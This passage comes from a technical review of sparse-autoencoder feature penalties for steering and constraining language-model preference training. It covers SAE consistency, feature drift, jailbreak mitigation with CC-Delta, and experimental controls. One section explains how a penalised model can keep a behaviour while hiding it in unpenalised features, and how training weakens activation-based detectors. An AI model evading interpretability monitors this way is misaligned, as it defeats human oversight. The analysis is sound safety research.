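Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty that covers many samples at once. For each pair of features with similar directions, it adds the lengths of the two features' vectors of values across a batch. If one feature represents a concept in two samples, with values of 3 and 4, the penalty is 5. If a different feature represents it in each sample, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7, so using one feature consistently now gives a lower penalty. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. Their theoretical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they examined. The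 constraint methods in earlier sections all use SAEs trained without this penalty, so those methods also need to find and group the related features.

### Would another SAE give the same constraint?

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without having found a unique set of features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as a strict match only if both the encoder and decoder directions agreed closely. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, strict matches rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. At 50 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but most features still had no strict match.

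The Gemma Scope SAEs that FPO uses were trained on at least 4 billion tokens, so these percentages don't apply to them directly. But Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work where SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learned substantially different features. Other studies they cite found that the spaces spanned by the features were much more similar across seeds than the individual features were, and that the features that varied between seeds contributed little to reconstruction.

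Two SAEs can therefore agree on a space but divide it up differently. Suppose SAE A has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), while SAE B has features along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). All four features are active, and training moves an activation by (0, 1):

| Features in the penalty | Squared change with SAE A | Squared change with SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0 | 0.36 |
| Both features | 1 | 1 |

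The penalty on one feature depends heavily on the choice of SAE, but the penalty on both doesn't. In this example, both SAEs give exactly the same penalty on the pair because the features within each SAE are perpendicular. Real features overlap and have thresholds, so even a broad penalty depends somewhat on the SAE. Still, FPO's main experiment should be less sensitive to the choice than its tests on selected features. Yin and colleagues could check this by repeating both experiments with a second SAE at the same layer.

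Some features are also poor targets in any SAE. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that about 20% of the features in standard ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 features were dead, meaning they were never active. A penalty on a dead feature does nothing unless training activates that feature.

Brzozowski and Chung also measured how well each feature's encoder direction $\mathbf e_i$ agrees with its decoder direction $\mathbf d_i$. Their alignment score is the inner product:

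$$a_i=\mathbf e_i\cdot\mathbf d_i$$

This matters because a penalty uses the encoder to measure a feature, while steering uses the decoder to add it. If training moves an activation by one unit of $\mathbf d_i$, the encoder's raw value for that feature changes by $a_i$. This measurement is correct when $a_i$ is 1, but when $a_i$ is near zero, training could add the feature's direction while barely changing the encoder's value.

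Across the types of SAE they examined, the scores clustered near either 0 or 1. Their remedy, fixing every score at 1 during SAE training, nearly eliminated dead features and made SAEs trained from different seeds more similar. A trainer who can't replace an existing SAE can still calculate the scores and exclude low-scoring features.

### Do features keep their meaning during training?

A feature keeps its meaning if the same kinds of text activate it and it still has the same effect on the output. Keeping the SAE fixed doesn't guarantee either, because the policy produces the activations and its later layers determine how they affect the output.

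Sinha and colleagues looked for stable features in models trained with six preference methods, including PPO, DPO, SimPO and ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning). For each of the three starting models, they chose an anchor, the feature with the highest average activation on selected content words. They then applied each starting model's SAE to the activations of the models trained from it. The anchor still had the highest average in all 18 trained models.

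However, ranking first doesn't show that the anchor feature kept its meaning. ORPO severely damaged Llama, lowering its MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12, but the anchor still ranked first. It also ranked first when Sinha and colleagues applied the layer 11 SAE to activations from layer 25. An SAE isn't designed to work 14 layers from the one it was trained on, so the anchor may represent something very general about the activations rather than a specific concept.

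An anchor can also keep its top ranking while changing a lot. ORPO weakened the anchor considerably in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM. The paper gives the fall in Qwen's median as 400%, which is impossible for a value that can't go below zero, so the size of the change is unclear. Other reasons for caution are that each model family has only one anchor, the SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, and the anchors have numbers such as 15132 although the paper says each SAE has 4,096 features.

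The same paper also uses a crosscoder, which compares models more directly. It learns one set of features for two models but gives each feature a separate decoder direction in each model, so researchers can measure changes in a shared feature's direction or strength. Most features remained shared after training, but DPO rotated many of them and ORPO weakened many. About 95% of each crosscoder's features were dead, so these results describe only the rest.

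Rotation matters for a constraint because the original encoder measures only the part of a feature that still points in the old direction. If a concept's direction turns by 60 degrees and its strength stays the same, its measured value falls by half. A freezing penalty would rise as if the feature had drifted, and so push against the change. A suppression penalty would fall as if the feature had been suppressed, even if the later layers had adapted and the behaviour was just as common.

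Miller and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence from a model that adapted around an SAE. They first fine-tuned the SAE on mathematics problems, with a penalty that pushed its decoder directions closer to perpendicular. They then froze the decoder and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B around it with low-rank updates. They ran the whole process at four penalty strengths, including zero.

All four versions started from the same SAE, and every reported feature had the same index in each. An index that stood for a particular first name in one version therefore stood for the same name in the others. If fine-tuning had reassigned features arbitrarily, the indices would probably have differed between versions.

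But this compares penalty strengths and doesn't directly compare the features before and after fine-tuning. All four versions used the same data, so they could have changed in the same way. The reported features mostly represent concrete things such as names and animals, and these features may be more stable than those for flattery or refusal. The encoder could also adapt during fine-tuning, whereas FPO keeps it fixed. Most importantly, the model learned mathematics by supervised training and gained nothing from changing what a feature meant.

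Replacing one feature with another worked more often when features were closer to perpendicular. Miller and colleagues replaced one name's feature with another's in 3,960 test cases. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the perpendicularity penalty and 74.9% with the strongest one, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same. If two directions have an inner product of 0.3, adding one unit of the first also adds 0.3 units along the second. Reducing this overlap should make it easier to constrain one feature without affecting others.

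### Why a constrained feature can become a poor measure

Before training, a feature may be a good measure of a behaviour because the two usually occur together. If the feature is penalised, the policy can lower its loss by reducing the behaviour, or by keeping the behaviour and representing it differently. When the preference data reward the behaviour, training may favour the second option because it lowers both the preference loss and the penalty.

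Gradient descent follows whatever change reduces the total loss, and the loss contains the feature's value, not the behaviour itself. A model can therefore learn to hide the behaviour without any intention to do so. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

Sinha and colleagues cite earlier studies that found related changes even without a feature penalty. In those studies, DPO made toxicity harder to detect in early layers, and reinforcement learning weakened detectors based on internal activations. In BLOCK-EM, after long training with a penalty on 20 features, misalignment returned through other features. The problem is probably worse for suppression than for freezing, because freezing also penalises a fall in the feature's value. But freezing can still miss a behaviour that grows through unpenalised features.

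A low value for a penalised feature is therefore weak evidence of safe behaviour. Testing the behaviour directly on new prompts gives better evidence. Keeping some detectors out of training also helps, because training puts no direct pressure on the policy to evade a detector that never affects the loss. Using such a detector repeatedly to choose between training runs would weaken this protection.

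### Do simpler methods work better?

Two influential results cast doubt on the practical value of SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models towards hundreds of concepts and found that SAEs did worse than prompting. SAEs were also worse than simple dense methods at detecting concepts. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts. Linear probes on the dense activations generalised better to new kinds of prompt than probes on SAE features.

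Neither study tested constraints during preference training, but both weaken the assumption that SAE features are the best way to isolate a concept. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They tested a defence called CC-Delta on four instruction-tuned models against 13 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

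CC-Delta compares the features on the words of a harmful request when the request appears alone and when it appears inside a jailbreak. It uses a statistical test to find features that shift consistently, ranks them by the size of the shift, and moves the top ones back while the model writes its answer. Dense steering uses the average difference between whole activations. At the same layer, CC-Delta gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than dense steering on all four models. It also preserved knowledge, instruction-following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. A method that fine-tunes the model against internal perturbations reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, but it offers a single fixed trade-off and can't be adjusted after training as CC-Delta can.

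The way CC-Delta selects features may help explain the disagreement. It often needed tens or hundreds of features to work well, and it chose them by their measured response to jailbreaks. AxBench steered with a single feature for each concept and used automatic labels to match features to concepts. A single feature could easily miss much of a concept that is split across several features, and automatic labels don't describe a feature's effect on the output. These choices could account for some of the earlier failures, but they explain less about Google DeepMind's results, because a trained probe can choose and combine features without using labels.

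Once its features and strength are fixed, CC-Delta also doesn't need to run the SAE, because the decoder is linear and the intervention is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the activation. Dense steering could add the same vector, so CC-Delta's advantage must come from how the SAE helps to choose it, perhaps by filtering out irrelevant differences. Using the same statistical test to select principal components instead of SAE features would show whether this filtering requires an SAE.

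### What does "equally strong" mean?

Comparisons like these also depend on how researchers match the strength of the methods. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* by calculating feature values for the same SAE in two ways, first with the SAE's encoder and then by fitting the values to each activation separately.

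One of their tests used Llama-3.1-8B and pairs of sentences, one of which should continue with "is" and the other with "are". They took the difference in selected features between the two sentences and added it to the activations of one of them, to see whether the model would switch to the other sentence's verb. They then rescaled the second method's intervention to match the first's, either in the total size of the change in the activations or in the KL divergence it caused in the next-token probabilities.

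Most of the apparent difference between the two methods came from the choice of matching rule. On 304 new test cases, the average gap between their effects was 0.181 logits after matching by size and 0.021 after matching by KL divergence. The encoder's intervention made the model switch verbs in 175 cases. After matching by size, the other method failed to cause a switch in 11 of these and caused one extra switch elsewhere. After matching by KL divergence, both methods caused switches in the same cases.

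No matching rule was always best. On 24 cases that tested "himself" and "herself", matching the size separately at each token left a gap of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL matching. The study compares methods within one SAE, so it doesn't show whether SAEs are better than dense methods. But the difficulty of choosing a matching rule applies to any comparison between a feature penalty and another constraint.

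Comparing a feature penalty with a KL penalty at one setting of each can't show which is better, because the difference may come from how strong each penalty is. Suppose the feature penalty gives a win rate of 54% with a KL divergence of 10 from the reference model, and the KL penalty gives 52% with a divergence of 5. Weakening the KL penalty might raise its divergence to 10 and its win rate to 55%, which would reverse the ranking. Assogba and colleagues handled this better by limiting the loss of usefulness and comparing the best safety each steering method could achieve within that limit.

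### The controls a constraint experiment needs

Four controls would separate the benefits of SAE features from the benefits of constraining training in general. They should use the same data and layer where a layer applies, with several penalty strengths for each:

- **Random features** show whether the choice of features matters. They need to be active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. With 50 of 16,000 features active at a time, 20 features picked purely at random would include an active one at only about 6% of tokens, so penalising them would do almost nothing.
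- **Dense activations** show whether the SAE is necessary. The penalty applies to changes in the whole activation, including the part that an SAE can't reconstruct.
- **Principal components** show whether any compact description would do. These are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and calculating them takes far less work than training an SAE. Storing 50 component values for each answer would take no more space than FPO's 50 features.
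- **An equally strong KL penalty** shows whether constraining the model's internals is better than constraining its outputs. Matching only by KL divergence could favour this penalty, because it limits that quantity directly, so researchers should also compare the methods at equal preference loss or equal loss of ability.

The published training studies include few of these controls:

| Method | Random features or directions | Dense activations | Principal components | KL penalty |
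|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | None reported | None reported | None reported | SimPO with a KL term, at one reported setting |
| CWAC | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| BLOCK-EM | 20 random features | None reported | None reported | Yes, with a worse trade-off |
| FSRL | None reported | Steering vectors from average differences | None reported | None reported |
| YaPO | None reported | BiPO's learned vector | None reported | None reported |
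| SparseRM | Random directions | Whole activation | None reported | Not applicable, because it filters data |

BLOCK-EM provides the best evidence that the choice of features matters, although its control with random features is informative only if those features were active often enough. The dense controls for FSRL and YaPO are steering vectors rather than penalties on dense activations, and they have far fewer trainable parameters than the SAE methods.
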